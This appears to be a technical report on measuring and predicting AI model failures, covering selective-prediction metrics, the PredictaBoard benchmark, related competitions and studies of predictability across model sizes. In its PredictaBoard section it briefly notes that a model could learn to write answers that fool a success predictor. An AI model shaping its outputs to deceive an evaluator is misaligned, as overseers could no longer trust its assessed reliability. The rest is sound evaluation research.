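The AUGRC also depends on how the area under the curve is calculated, which research papers don't always report. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, connects the points on the curve with straight lines and measures the area beneath them. In the first example, this method gives 0.135 and 0.125, the same as the formula. A simpler method, which adds up the curve's height at the end of each step, gives 0.150 for both A and B. The difference between the methods shrinks as the test set grows, but on a small test set it can determine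 which of two closely matched systems scores better.

Ties also cause problems. A predictor that only counts products ranks all of Birch's one-product letters equally, and their order in the file shouldn't affect the score. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, handles ties by using the expected error rate under a random order within each tied group.

*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) shows how hard it is to check a published area without such details. The original study had reported an AURC of 0.311 for both a yes-or-no warning flag and a finer count of warning signs. The two areas should generally differ over the full curve, because the count also ranks the 79 answers that the flag leaves tied. They would be identical if the calculation stopped at 73.7% coverage, which excludes those answers. But a perfect ranking would then have an area of about 0.01,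 and the study reported 0.068. The reproduction calculated the area both ways and found that the shorter range made the effect smaller but didn't reverse it.

### When some errors cost more than others

The PVR and both area scores count every error the same, however serious it is. At 20% tolerance, B accepts six instances with one error and A accepts five with one error, so B looks slightly better. But if B's error sends a customer's threat of legal action to the wrong department, while A's only delays a refund by a day, the office might well prefer A.

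Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give each of 15,000 questions its own cost of error. Language models compared the questions four at a time and picked those on which a mistake would have the greatest and the least consequences. Lei and colleagues turned these choices into a numerical cost *L* for each question and compared a selection with human judgements. A correct answer earns 1, and withholding an answer to a question that has one costs *C*. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it is worth *p* − *L*(1 − *p*), and this is at least as good as withholding it when

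$$p\ge\frac{L-C}{1+L}$$

Lei and colleagues mainly use *C* = 2. The required chance of success is then 73% when the penalty for an error is 10, and 94% when it is 50. A single cut-off for all instances is therefore wrong when penalties differ, even if the predictor is perfectly calibrated.

Their summary score, UtilityAUC, replaces right and wrong with these gains and losses and rescales the area so that the best possible result is 1. They tested 20 recent language models. Qwen3.5 Plus, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 correctly answered nearly the same share of the answerable questions (60.5% to 61.0%), but their UtilityAUC scores were 0.757, 0.820 and 0.748. The gains and losses may explain only part of this gap, because the models also differed in how often they declined questions that had no proper answer. The main comparison also used only whether a model answered, with no graded estimate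 of success, so it can't show how much a good predictor would help. The values assigned to the gains and losses come mostly from language models' opinions, and a buyer would have to replace them with its own.

### One tolerance, an area or a plot

An office that knows its tolerance should compare the systems' coverage at that tolerance. The result is easy to act on because it gives the number of letters the system can handle and the number left for clerks. However, a small change in the tolerance can change which system wins, as it does between A and B at 25%. To guard against this, the office can also calculate coverage at, say, half and double its tolerance.

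An area score is more useful for a public ranking, where nobody knows what readers will tolerate. But it hides crossings like the one between A and B, so a ranking that reports an area should also show the curves.

The third option is to plot accuracy against predictability, which Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss among the possible extensions of their benchmark. If AUROC measures predictability, A would be at 0.70 accuracy and 0.57 AUROC, and B at 0.50 and 1.00. A developer can see from this that A needs a better predictor and B needs a better system. A buyer learns less, because neither pair beats the other on both axes, and the plot doesn't show how many instances either could accept. The result also depends on how predictability is measured. With the Brier score, a system that always fails counts as one of the best trade-offs, since nothing beats it on that axis. With Winkler's score,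 it gets 0 on both axes and is no longer among them.

The work of labelling may also decide the matter, because comparing pairs by area takes more labels than comparing systems by accuracy. A label is the correct answer for an instance, such as the department a letter should have gone to. If Alder and Birch send a letter to the same department, the correct answer can't affect which of them is more accurate, so the office needn't look it up. But it can affect which pair has the better area, because one predictor may have ranked the letter first and the other last.

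Kuboyama measured the difference in 108 comparisons on nine datasets. Labelling only the instances on which at least two candidates disagreed, about a fifth of the total, settled every choice by accuracy but none by AUGRC. Even someone who knew in advance which labels to look up would have needed 56% to 57% of the labels on average to be certain of the winner by AUGRC, whatever the remaining labels were. Finding a candidate close to the best was easier. With 80% of the labels, Kuboyama's procedure identified the exact winner in 30 of the 108 comparisons, and a candidate within 0.005 of the best AUGRC in 76.

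Comparing pairs at fixed cut-offs requires fewer labels, because errors among rejected letters don't count. The office has to look up the right department only for letters that at least one pair accepts.

### A reporting checklist

A vendor or researcher who publishes a score for a pair should report enough for a buyer to recalculate it for a different tolerance:

- the version of the system, the type of predictor, its budget, and whether it sees the system's answers;
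- the system's accuracy with nothing rejected, and the number of successes and failures in the test set;
- the full accuracy-rejection curve, or at least the error rate at several fixed coverages (*ShiftGuard* uses 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%);
- the coverage at a tolerance chosen before anyone saw the results, with the number of accepted instances and the number of errors among them;
- how the researchers set the cut-off, and the error rate it produced on instances they hadn't used to set it;
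- for an area score, the exact formula, the range of coverage, and the treatment of ties;
- a range of uncertainty for each score, for example from recalculating it on many random resamples of the test set, using the same resamples for every candidate;
- the predictor's AUROC, and its Brier score next to that of a constant guess, or Winkler's score;
- whether an abstention counts as an error, a rejection or a success;
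- the assumed costs of errors and of rejected instances, if these vary.

The most useful item for a buyer is a file that lists the predicted probability and the outcome for each test instance, one per row. The office can use it to draw the curve for its own tolerance, apply its own costs, and check whether a pair's coverage depends on one or two lucky results.

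## What PredictaBoard found

In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi and colleagues scored 41 language models together with their success predictors. They open with two invented driving systems. The less accurate one is safer because it fails mainly at night, so its failures are easier to predict. Judging by their measurements, real models in 2024 hardly ever offered such a choice between accuracy and predictable failure.

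### Models, questions and predictors

Anyone can download 38 of the models, which range from 410 million to 95 billion parameters. Their results come from a public leaderboard on the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other three models are versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Pacchiardi and colleagues split 11,383 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers academic and professional subjects, into fixed sets for training, validation and testing. They reserved all 5,761 instances of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, for a test on unfamiliar material, but had no results on it for GPT-4o.

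Each predictor turns the question into numbers in one of four ways. One uses OpenAI's text embeddings, two use older methods that learn a list of numbers for each word (Word2Vec) or also for parts of words (FastText), and the simplest uses the single words in the question. A classifier, either XGBoost or one of two forms of logistic regression, then estimates the chance of success. This makes 12 predictors for each model and 492 model-predictor pairs in all. The researchers also trained small language models as predictors but left them out of the paper because they weren't competitive.

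No predictor may use the model's answers, partly because a model could learn to write answers that fool the predictor. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare this risk to the way training on human feedback can make a model's answers more persuasive. The rules allow predictors to use the model's internal activations, but none of the 12 does, so the same code works for any model.

### Results on familiar questions

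Most predictors did about as well as chance or a constant guess on the MMLU-Pro test questions. Only a few were noticeably better, with an AUROC near 0.7 or a Winkler's score near 0.15. In the complaint-letter example, Birch's predictor got a Winkler's score of 0.78 by counting products.

The table shows six of the leading pairs, all of which use OpenAI's embeddings. It labels the two forms of logistic regression LR1 and LR2.

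| Model and predictor | Accuracy | Coverage at 20% tolerance | At 10% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024, LR2 | 75.6% | 80.8% | 22.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024, LR2 | 75.6% | 84.8% | 19.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024, LR1 | 75.6% | 78.8% | 16.2% | 5.1% |
| Tess v2.5.2 (72B), LR2 | 55.9% | 24.2% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B), LR1 | 55.5% | 23.2% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 Synthia (70B), LR1 | 46.9% | 13.1% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

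The figures at 20% tolerance look good mainly because GPT-4o's error rate of 24.4% was already close to the target, so a modest predictor could remove enough errors to meet it. At 10% tolerance, the best pair has to reject 78% of the questions, and GPT-4o would have answered about 71% of those correctly. A perfect predictor would accept all the questions GPT-4o gets right and a few it gets wrong, or 84% of the total.

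Pacchiardi and colleagues report that coverage is near zero for every pair at tolerances below 5%. They point out that very low tolerances are the ones that matter when an AI system could cause a catastrophe.

The ranking also changes with the tolerance. The May version of GPT-4o leads at 20%. The August version leads at 10% with LR2 and at 5% with LR1, but with LR2 it accepts nothing at 5%. The changes at 5% may be mostly luck. Every published coverage is a multiple of 1/99, which suggests that PredictaBoard checked 100 evenly spaced rejection rates. If so, the best coverage at 5% is five steps above zero, and the open models' coverages are two or three. These coverages are also the highest of 492 results, and PredictaBoard chose the cut-offs on the test questions themselves, so a buyer should expect somewhat lower coverage on new questions.

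### Did a less accurate model ever win?

At tolerances of 20% and 10%, all five leading pairs use one of the two most accurate models, the May and August versions of GPT-4o. At 5%, three of the five leading pairs use less accurate open models, but a pair using GPT-4o still comes first. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that every leading pair uses a model from the top quarter by accuracy, though Llama 3 Synthia, the eleventh most accurate of the 41 models, only just qualifies.

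One published comparison, between GPT-4o and calme-2.1, comes close to showing a trade-off between accuracy and predictability. Calme-2.1, a 72-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5, answered 58% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. GPT-4o has the larger coverage at 20% tolerance and calme-2.1 at 10%. But GPT-4o's predictor here uses single words, while calme-2.1's uses OpenAI's embeddings. With those embeddings and the same classifier, GPT-4o's predictor accepts 16.2% of the questions at 10% tolerance, and no open model's predictor accepts more than 12.1%. A good predictor can therefore make up for a model's lower accuracy if the more accurate model has a poor predictor, but a buyer who can build the good predictor for both models should still choose GPT-4o.

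A less accurate model could have won with a much better predictor. With a perfect one, Llama 3.1 would have a coverage of about 62% at 10% tolerance, compared with GPT-4o's 22.2%. In PredictaBoard's opening diagram, a system with 66% accuracy loses to one with 50% accuracy that has a nearly perfect predictor. That predictor's Brier score of 0.029 corresponds to a Winkler's score of 0.88, about six times the best that any real pair achieved.

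The less accurate but more predictable system is System A in the driving example and System B in that diagram. The caption to another diagram gives 80% and 60% as rejection rates, but the drawing labels them as non-rejection rates, so a reader who relies on the caption would pick the wrong winner.

#### Are accurate models easier to predict?

In an appendix, Pacchiardi and colleagues plot each predictor's AUROC against its model's accuracy. The two tend to rise together. Predictors with a high AUROC always belong to accurate models, though an accurate model can have a poor predictor. A weaker model therefore seems unlikely to be more predictable.

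Guessing probably explains part of the pattern. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten answer options, and the four weakest models answer only 11% to 19% of them correctly. As with the random complaint router, no predictor can tell which guesses will succeed. The predictors for inaccurate models couldn't beat a constant prediction on Winkler's score, and the richest text representation did worst. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that these predictors overfitted, learning chance patterns in the training questions, and that the models may be inherently hard to predict.

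The appendix also contains slight evidence in the other direction. The points form two clusters, and within the cluster with the more accurate models, higher accuracy goes with lower AUROC.

The published areas under the accuracy-rejection curve agree with this. For a model with accuracy *a*, a random ranking gives an average area of *a*. A perfect predictor keeps accepted accuracy at 1 until it runs out of successes, so the largest possible area is

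$$\text{Area}_{\max}=a(1-\ln a)$$

For GPT-4o, the area could therefore range from 0.756 to about 0.967, and its best predictor reached 0.850, or 44% of the way up that range. Llama 3.1 could range from 0.555 to 0.882 and reached 0.720, or 50% of the way. The figures for Tess and Llama 3 Synthia are 49% and 52%. These differences are small and may overstate how well the open models did. Their pairs made the list by having few errors among their safest questions, and the area score weighs those errors most heavily. Still, there is no evidence here that GPT-4o's failures were easier to predict than those of the weaker models on the list, and it probably won because it failed less often.

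### Which failures the predictor missed

Pacchiardi and colleagues looked at individual mistakes by one predictor, LR2 with OpenAI's embeddings, for the August version of GPT-4o. They describe this as the best pair at 20% tolerance, but in their figures the May version has higher coverage at that tolerance (84.8% against 80.8%). The August version is the best only at 10% tolerance.

PredictaBoard examined the five wrong answers that the predictor had rated most likely to be right, and the five right answers it had rated least likely. The unexpected failures were on short questions from several disciplines, many of which looked easy. The unexpected successes were on very long questions, often about law or engineering. One of these questions was about a Detroit shop owner who carried more than $10,000 in cash into Canada without reporting it, and the predictor gave GPT-4o a 35% chance of answering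 it correctly.

Ten examples from the extremes suggest that the predictor used a question's length and subject as rough signs of difficulty, though they can't establish what it had learned. This would help explain why coverage fell at strict tolerances. A short question that looks easy is ranked near the top, and a few failures there are enough to exceed a 5% limit.

Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that the predictor's estimates were reasonable and that the model caused these failures. Someone reading the questions might have made the same estimates. But a predictor with access to more than the text might have done better, so the examples don't show that the failures were unpredictable.

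### Results on unfamiliar questions

The predictors did worse on BIG-Bench Hard, especially in calibration. AUROC ranged from roughly 0.35 to 0.6, so some predictors ranked failures above successes more often than not. The best coverage was 49.5% at 20% tolerance and 4% at 10%, and none of the leading pairs had any coverage at 5%.

The leading pairs changed too, which Pacchiardi and colleagues take as a sign that the best pairs on familiar questions may not generalize best. But GPT-4o, which had dominated the MMLU-Pro results, couldn't appear in these, so the leaders had to change at the tolerances where it had taken all five places.

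The change in the best predictors is better evidence. All the leading pairs on MMLU-Pro used OpenAI's embeddings, while most of those on BIG-Bench Hard used FastText or Word2Vec. On BIG-Bench Hard, calme-2.1's coverage with the same classifier was 49.5% using FastText and 37.4% using OpenAI's embeddings. So someone who chose a text representation from the MMLU-Pro results would have lost coverage of about an eighth of the questions there.

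Accuracy still mattered. At 20% tolerance, all five leading pairs used calme-2.1, the most accurate of the 38 open models on both collections. Calme-2.1 answered 72.5% of BIG-Bench Hard questions correctly, not far below GPT-4o's 75.6% on MMLU-Pro. But to reach 80% accuracy, the best pair using calme-2.1 had to reject about half the questions, while the best pair using GPT-4o had to reject only 15%.

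### What has followed

Pacchiardi and colleagues designed PredictaBoard so that other teams could submit models and predictors, and they said a competition was coming. The PredictaBoard website shows their own results but no leaderboard or outside entries. Nobody seems to have published PredictaBoard scores for newer models, so the benchmark's rankings are of little use for choosing among the models on sale now.

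Four of the seven authors have since worked on *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2026 and has its own collaborative platform.

Other researchers have tested kinds of predictor that PredictaBoard allows but didn't try. For example, Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on activations, but they used different models and questions, so their results don't show that probes would raise coverage on MMLU-Pro.

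Models can also predict their own success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chances of solving each of 1,140 Python coding tasks before attempting it, and every model overestimated its success rate. The researchers turned reasoning off for this test because a reasoning model could have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before giving an estimate. A benchmark that bars predictors from seeing answers would need a similar precaution.

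In *RPRA* (2026), models predicted how another language model, acting as a judge, would score their replies. Reasoning models were often better at this, while smaller models typically did only as well as random guessing, or worse. Because results varied so much between datasets, *RPRA* also considered a simpler aid, a "report card" listing the model's most common score on each dataset.

### Other rankings

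AIMS, a laboratory at Stanford, runs the current competition most similar to PredictaBoard. It began in April 2026 with an August deadline, according to AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open* (2026). It is now part of the 2026 programme of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open* gives a deadline of 20 November.

AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* sets out the rules. Teams submit a program that estimates the chance that a given AI system will answer a given question correctly, without running the system. The questions come from benchmarks that the organizers keep hidden. The program can see up to 31 past results for each combination of system and benchmark, and the organizers score it after 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of them. If *B*ₙ is the Brier score after *n* results, the final score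 is

$$0.1B_0+0.2B_1+0.2B_3+0.2B_7+0.2B_{15}+0.1B_{31}$$

The score puts most of its weight on small numbers of results, so it rewards programs that learn quickly. Hidden benchmarks also make the contest a harder test of generalization than a random split of MMLU-Pro. But the organizers choose the AI systems, so the contest ranks only predictors and can't reward a team for finding or building a more predictable system.

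A good score in this contest also doesn't require much ability to tell which questions a system will fail. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) describes an entry that starts from a single unknown success rate for each system and benchmark. It takes an initial estimate *m* from public results and gives it the weight of two observations. After *k* successes in *n* revealed results, the estimate is

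$$\frac{2m+k}{2+n}$$

If *m* is 60% and the system succeeds on 2 of the first 7 questions, the estimate falls to about 36%. In this basic form, every question in a benchmark gets the same estimate, which helps someone decide whether to use a system for a whole type of work but not which instances to reject. The entry scored 0.188 in its one online evaluation, better than the 0.25 that a constant guess of 50% would score. If the submitted version used a single rate per benchmark, it did this without separating easy questions from hard ones.

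The Technical University of Denmark's *Predictive Uncertainty Challenge 2026* (2026) scores a system and its confidence together. Entrants classify photographs from wildlife cameras and submit a probability for each possible label. The organizers combine four rankings of the entries, based on calibration error, the Brier score, a penalty for giving the true label a low probability, and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. As in PredictaBoard, teams can improve either the classifier or its confidence, but the combined ranking doesn't show how many photographs an entry could handle at a given error tolerance.

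Two other rankings measure related qualities. NVIDIA's *SCORE Leaderboard* tests whether a model gives the same answer when the wording of a question changes. A model can be consistently wrong, so this test is closer to predicting a model's behaviour than its success. Pacchiardi and colleagues contrast their own benchmark with RouterBench, which ranks routers by the quality and cost of the answers. A router is a program that sends each question to one of a fixed set of models.

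| Ranking | What entrants supply | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *PredictaBoard* | A language model, a predictor, or both | Coverage at set error tolerances, and area under the accuracy-rejection curve |
| AIMS | A predictor | Brier score as past results accumulate |
| Technical University of Denmark | An image classifier with its confidence | Combined rank on four measures |
| NVIDIA | A language model | Range of accuracy, and consistency across wordings |
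| RouterBench | A rule for choosing among models | Quality and cost of answers |

Of these five, only PredictaBoard reports how much work a pair can accept within an error tolerance, the figure the complaints office needs. The office would have to run the published method on its own letters to get that figure for Alder and Birch.

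## Comparing model families and sizes

AI companies often sell a model in several sizes and replace the whole range within months, so a buyer may have to choose between a small and a large version, or between last year's model and this year's. The larger or newer model is usually more accurate. It is harder to establish whether its failures are also easier to foresee, partly because the Brier score favours accurate models even when their failures are no easier to foresee.

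### When accuracy looks like predictability

Suppose a vendor offers a system in two sizes. The small one is right on 50% of test questions and the large one on 90%. As with Alder and Birch, if a forecaster always gives a system's overall success rate *q* as the chance that it will answer correctly, the expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.25 for the small system and 0.09 for the large one. The large system therefore looks far more predictable, even though the forecaster is no better at telling which questions it will get wrong.

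The problem remains after the buyer trains a proper predictor for each system. If the scores are then 0.15 and 0.08, the large system still has the better one. But a fairer measure is how much of the constant guess's loss the predictor removes:

$$\text{Share removed}=1-\frac{B}{q(1-q)}$$

Here *B* is the predictor's Brier score. The share removed is 40% for the small system and 11% for the large one, so the small system's failures are easier to foresee. Zhou and colleagues' *Predictable artificial intelligence* lists an external predictor's Brier scores for four sizes of GPT-3, which improve from 0.144 on the smallest to 0.125 on the largest. But accuracy also rose, from about 52% to 69%, and the share removed is roughly 42% for both.

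Winkler's score and AUROC also avoid this problem, but AUROC depends on the mix of questions. For example, a model might get 50 of 100 hard questions right, with no pattern anyone can find, so its AUROC is 0.5. If the tester adds 100 obviously easy questions that the model always gets right, the AUROC rises to 0.83 even though the model hasn't changed. A buyer should therefore compare AUROCs only between candidates that answered the same questions.

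### The 2024 study of three families

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied predictability from the user's side. People tend to give a model the tasks they consider easy, so the researchers asked whether newer models had a range of easy questions on which they no longer failed.

The researchers tested 32 models released from 2020 to 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. Some were raw models, which had only learned to continue a text. The others had further training, such as learning to follow instructions or to give answers that human raters prefer. Nine pairs of LLaMA and BLOOM models differed only in this further training, which helped the researchers separate its effects from those of size.

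| Task | Instances | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers of up to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries |
| Solving anagrams of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Naming the largest city within a given distance of another | 2,341 | Obscurity of the starting city |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 1,544 | People's judgements |
| Reformatting or editing information | 730 | Length of the text and amount of change |

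In a survey, mostly non-expert participants estimated how hard such questions were. The researchers used the estimates to put all five tasks on one difficulty scale from 0 to 100, where the number is the percentage of people expected to fail. Rearranging "efe" into a word has a difficulty of 18, and adding 24427 and 7120 has a difficulty of 35. The researchers then asked the models every question in 15 wordings and used a program to sort about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

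How difficult people find a question was a good guide to whether models would succeed, and every model did worse as questions got harder. Even the best models made mistakes on very easy questions. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60% correct on the easiest level of any task, with science scores corrected for guessing. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty.

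The further training also replaced avoidance with wrong answers. For example, an old model might answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, avoid 50 and get 10 wrong, while its successor answers 60 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The successor is more accurate, but the user has to catch more than three times as many wrong answers. Avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4, and avoidance rarely rose as quickly as errors did as questions got harder. Among the raw models, larger ones gave more wrong answers as well as more correct ones.

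After further training, the newer models were less sensitive to wording, and their answers were more likely to stay right (or wrong) when the wording changed. Some variation remained at every level of difficulty, and wordings that worked well on hard questions sometimes caused more errors on easy ones. A user who chooses a prompt because it worked on a hard question could therefore lose accuracy on routine work.

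In a second survey, participants judged whether each of the models' answers was correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers, including on questions they could recognise as hard. The models and the participants both made few errors only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Answers to both are simple to verify. With an anagram, for example, anyone can see whether the word uses the right letters.

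#### What the title claims

Strong evidence shows that these models had no general safe region of easy questions. The claim that they became "less reliable" needs qualifying. The study counts text that doesn't answer the question as avoidance, and raw models often produced such text. This output doesn't show that a model could detect questions it couldn't answer, although a user can see at once that it is useless. Some of the older models' predictability also came from consistent failure. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues note that early models failed so often at simple sums that nobody used them for addition.

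They also treat the trend as avoidable. They suggest that developers caused it by pursuing benchmark scores and penalising answers that sounded unsure, and that training could instead penalise errors on easy questions more heavily.

The study left out models that use tools or reason at length. In an online supplement, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues gave dozens of examples from four 2024 models, including OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. For example, o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but answered "mummy" when given the letters of "yummy". Both o1 models could spend more than 100 seconds on a very hard question and still get it wrong. The researchers picked these examples to show that the problems persisted, so the examples don't show how common the failures were.

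Nobody seems to have repeated the full study on models from 2025 or 2026, or published a rebuttal based on them. Some narrower evidence suggests that current models fail in more recognisable places. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) reports nearly perfect accuracy on structured questions, with errors concentrated in probability calculations and areas where the science is still changing. A genetics teacher could plan around those two areas. But the test covered one subject in multiple-choice form, and its results may not hold for clinical work.

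### What trained predictors find

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* gives a more favourable picture of large models. The researchers rated each question on 18 scales for the abilities and knowledge it demands, then trained a random forest to predict from these ratings whether a model would succeed. Zhou and colleagues reprint the results for 15 models on 20 benchmarks. The table shows nine of these models, with their sizes in billions of parameters where known. DeepSeek made the distilled models by training versions of Qwen on the output of its reasoning model R1.

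| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 21.6% | 0.785 | 0.733 |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 46.3% | 0.820 | 0.799 |
| Llama 3.2 (90B) | 64.5% | 0.860 | 0.834 |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 68.3% | 0.870 | 0.843 |
| R1-distilled Qwen (1.5B) | 35.3% | 0.781 | 0.757 |
| R1-distilled Qwen (14B) | 69.8% | 0.828 | 0.808 |
| R1-distilled Qwen (32B) | 74.8% | 0.841 | 0.812 |
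| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| o1 | 84.3% | 0.853 | 0.811 |

Within the Llama and Qwen families, larger models were easier to predict on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. AUROC also tended to rise with accuracy in *PredictaBoard*, probably in part because weak models guess more. Calibration error, in contrast, was lowest for Babbage-002, an old OpenAI model that answered only 10% of the questions correctly.

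How a model was trained also mattered. OpenAI's o1 was much more accurate than GPT-4o but slightly harder to predict, and two other kinds of predictor gave the same result. Llama 3.1 and the 14-billion-parameter distilled model had nearly equal accuracy, but Llama's AUROC was 0.04 higher. These comparisons suggest that reasoning models may be less predictable than other models of similar accuracy, though the models also differ in many other ways.

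The AUGRC formula given earlier, in which lower scores are better, shows how much lower accuracy such a difference in AUROC can offset. Llama 3.1 scores 0.078 against 0.082 for the 14-billion-parameter model, so its extra 0.04 of AUROC more than made up for being 1.5 percentage points less accurate. GPT-4o has a similar lead in AUROC over the 32-billion-parameter model, but it is 3.5 points less accurate and scores slightly worse, at 0.065 against 0.062. Even with a perfect predictor, GPT-4o could score no better than 0.041, which is still worse than o1's 0.032.

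A buyer with a strict tolerance might rank the models differently, and the models are more than a year and a half old. But this is a rare case where published results support choosing a very slightly less accurate system because its failures are easier to predict.

### Why both results can be true

The *Nature* study found no region free of errors, while trained predictors ranked successes and failures well. Both can be true because a good ranking doesn't guarantee a safe region. Suppose a model gets 97% of 500 easy questions right and 30% of 500 hard ones. A predictor that only separates easy from hard has an AUROC of 0.86, similar to the best in the table. But the model gets 3% of the easy questions wrong, so a buyer with a 2% tolerance can't accept either group.

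The predictors also use different amounts of information. A person who goes by difficulty has one rough feature, which describes what is hard for people. The random forest has 18 ratings and many past results, so it can learn what is hard for a particular model. Mixing 20 benchmarks may also raise its score, because it can learn which ones a model does better on. On unfamiliar tasks, replacing the 18 ratings with an older kind of text embedding lowered the AUROC for o1 from 0.811 to 0.730, a bigger change than the one between Llama's 11-billion- and 90-billion-parameter models.

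People can also go wrong when they judge an AI system by how hard a task is for humans. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which one mistake on an easy question made participants distrust an AI system, while one success on a hard question made them trust it too much. The participants' forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.25, compared with 0.15 for a calibrated predictor (lower is better). A larger model can therefore become more predictable to a trained assessor while still confusing its users.

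### Random and systematic errors

Some failures happen every time a model is asked a certain question, while others happen only on some attempts. An anticipative predictor, which works before the model answers, can't fully predict the second kind. For example, one model might always fail on the same 30 of 100 questions, while another has a 30% chance of failing on each. Both are right 70% of the time. A perfect predictor could identify the first model's 30 failures and reach a Brier score of 0, but no anticipative predictor could do better than 0.21 on the second. Repeating the questions wouldn't help the first model, but asking the second model five times and taking the majority answer would raise its accuracy to about 84%, if each question has two possible answers and the attempts are independent.

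Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how this balance changes with size and with the length of a model's reasoning. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and divided its error into bias, the part that is the same on average, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. They call the share due to variance error-incoherence:

$$\text{Error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

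A value of 0 means all the error is consistent, and 1 means all of it is random. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family up to 32 billion parameters.

Errors were more random on questions that took more reasoning. Those questions may simply have been harder, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but considerably less consistent. Changing the settings to allow more reasoning, however, slightly reduced the random share of errors for every model except Sonnet 4.

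As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less random on easy questions but tended to become more random on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate artificial task, small models learned to imitate a step-by-step mathematical search. As these models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance.

A higher random share doesn't necessarily mean more random error. If squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, the random share rises from 25% to 50%, but the amount of random error halves. The best Brier score a predictor can reach depends on that amount, not the share. Even so, Hägele and colleagues offer a possible reason why o1 was harder to predict than GPT-4o, and why Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes did worse on some material when a model reasoned for longer. Neither the o1 comparison nor the probe results separate random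 failures from systematic ones, so the explanation remains untested.

Random failure can also matter more than average accuracy. *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* (2026) describes a test in which twelve models were each run three times. Most were highly accurate when they completed the task, but several failed completely on at least one run. A buyer who ran each model only once could have missed these failures and chosen one of the unreliable models.

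### Errors that models share

If different model families fail on the same questions, a predictor trained on one family may work for another. In the medical genetics test of five models, different families made identical errors on the hardest questions. Shared training data could explain this, but the test couldn't establish the cause. Hägele and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 as evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models get larger and more capable.

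*Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that as models reason better overall, their remaining mistakes look more like people's. This could help someone who knows the typical fallacies to foresee failures. The finding doesn't mean that models fail on the questions people find hard, since people often commit fallacies on problems that seem easy.

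Shared errors make a second model less useful as a fallback. Suppose two models each send 100 of 1,000 letters to the wrong department. If their errors are independent, the second would correctly route about 90 of the letters the first got wrong. If they share 60 errors, it would correctly route only 40. Comparing their answers would also miss every error in which both chose the same wrong department.

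A predictor may not carry over even between similar models. The shared assessor in *100 instances is all you need* requires a new model's results on only a few instances, but it works less well on questions that differ from its training data. Before building an assessor, a buyer can also check how a new family performs on whole tasks. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) looked for a small set of tasks that could be used to predict a model's performance on the rest of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. They found a set that was as informative about new families as BIG-bench Hard and a third of its size. Variety was important, so a buyer's sample should cover different kinds of work.

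### A procedure for comparing candidates

Suppose Birch's vendor releases a larger version, Birch Large. To find out whether its failures are more predictable than Birch's, the complaints office can compare the two models as follows.

1. Run both versions on the same letters, with the settings they would have in daily use, and give their predictors the same budget.
2. Calculate each predictor's AUROC and the share of the constant guess's loss that it removes.
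3. Ask clerks to mark the letters they consider easiest, and count each version's errors on them.
4. Run each version five times on a sample of letters to estimate how much of its error is random.
5. Test Birch's predictor on Birch Large's results. If it still ranks them well, the office may be able to reuse it, but the two versions probably share many errors and would make poor fallbacks for each other.

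For the fourth step, if a version routes a letter correctly in *k* of *n* runs, the estimate of its random error on that letter is

$$\frac{k(n-k)}{n(n-1)}$$

Four successes in five runs give 0.20. The average over all the sampled letters estimates the lowest Brier score that any predictor could reach before seeing the answers. The office might get these results:

| | Birch | Birch Large |
|---|---|---|
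| Accuracy | 85% | 93% |
| Brier score of a constant guess | 0.128 | 0.065 |
| Brier score of the trained predictor | 0.049 | 0.045 |
| Share of loss removed | 62% | 31% |
| Random error | 0.010 | 0.030 |

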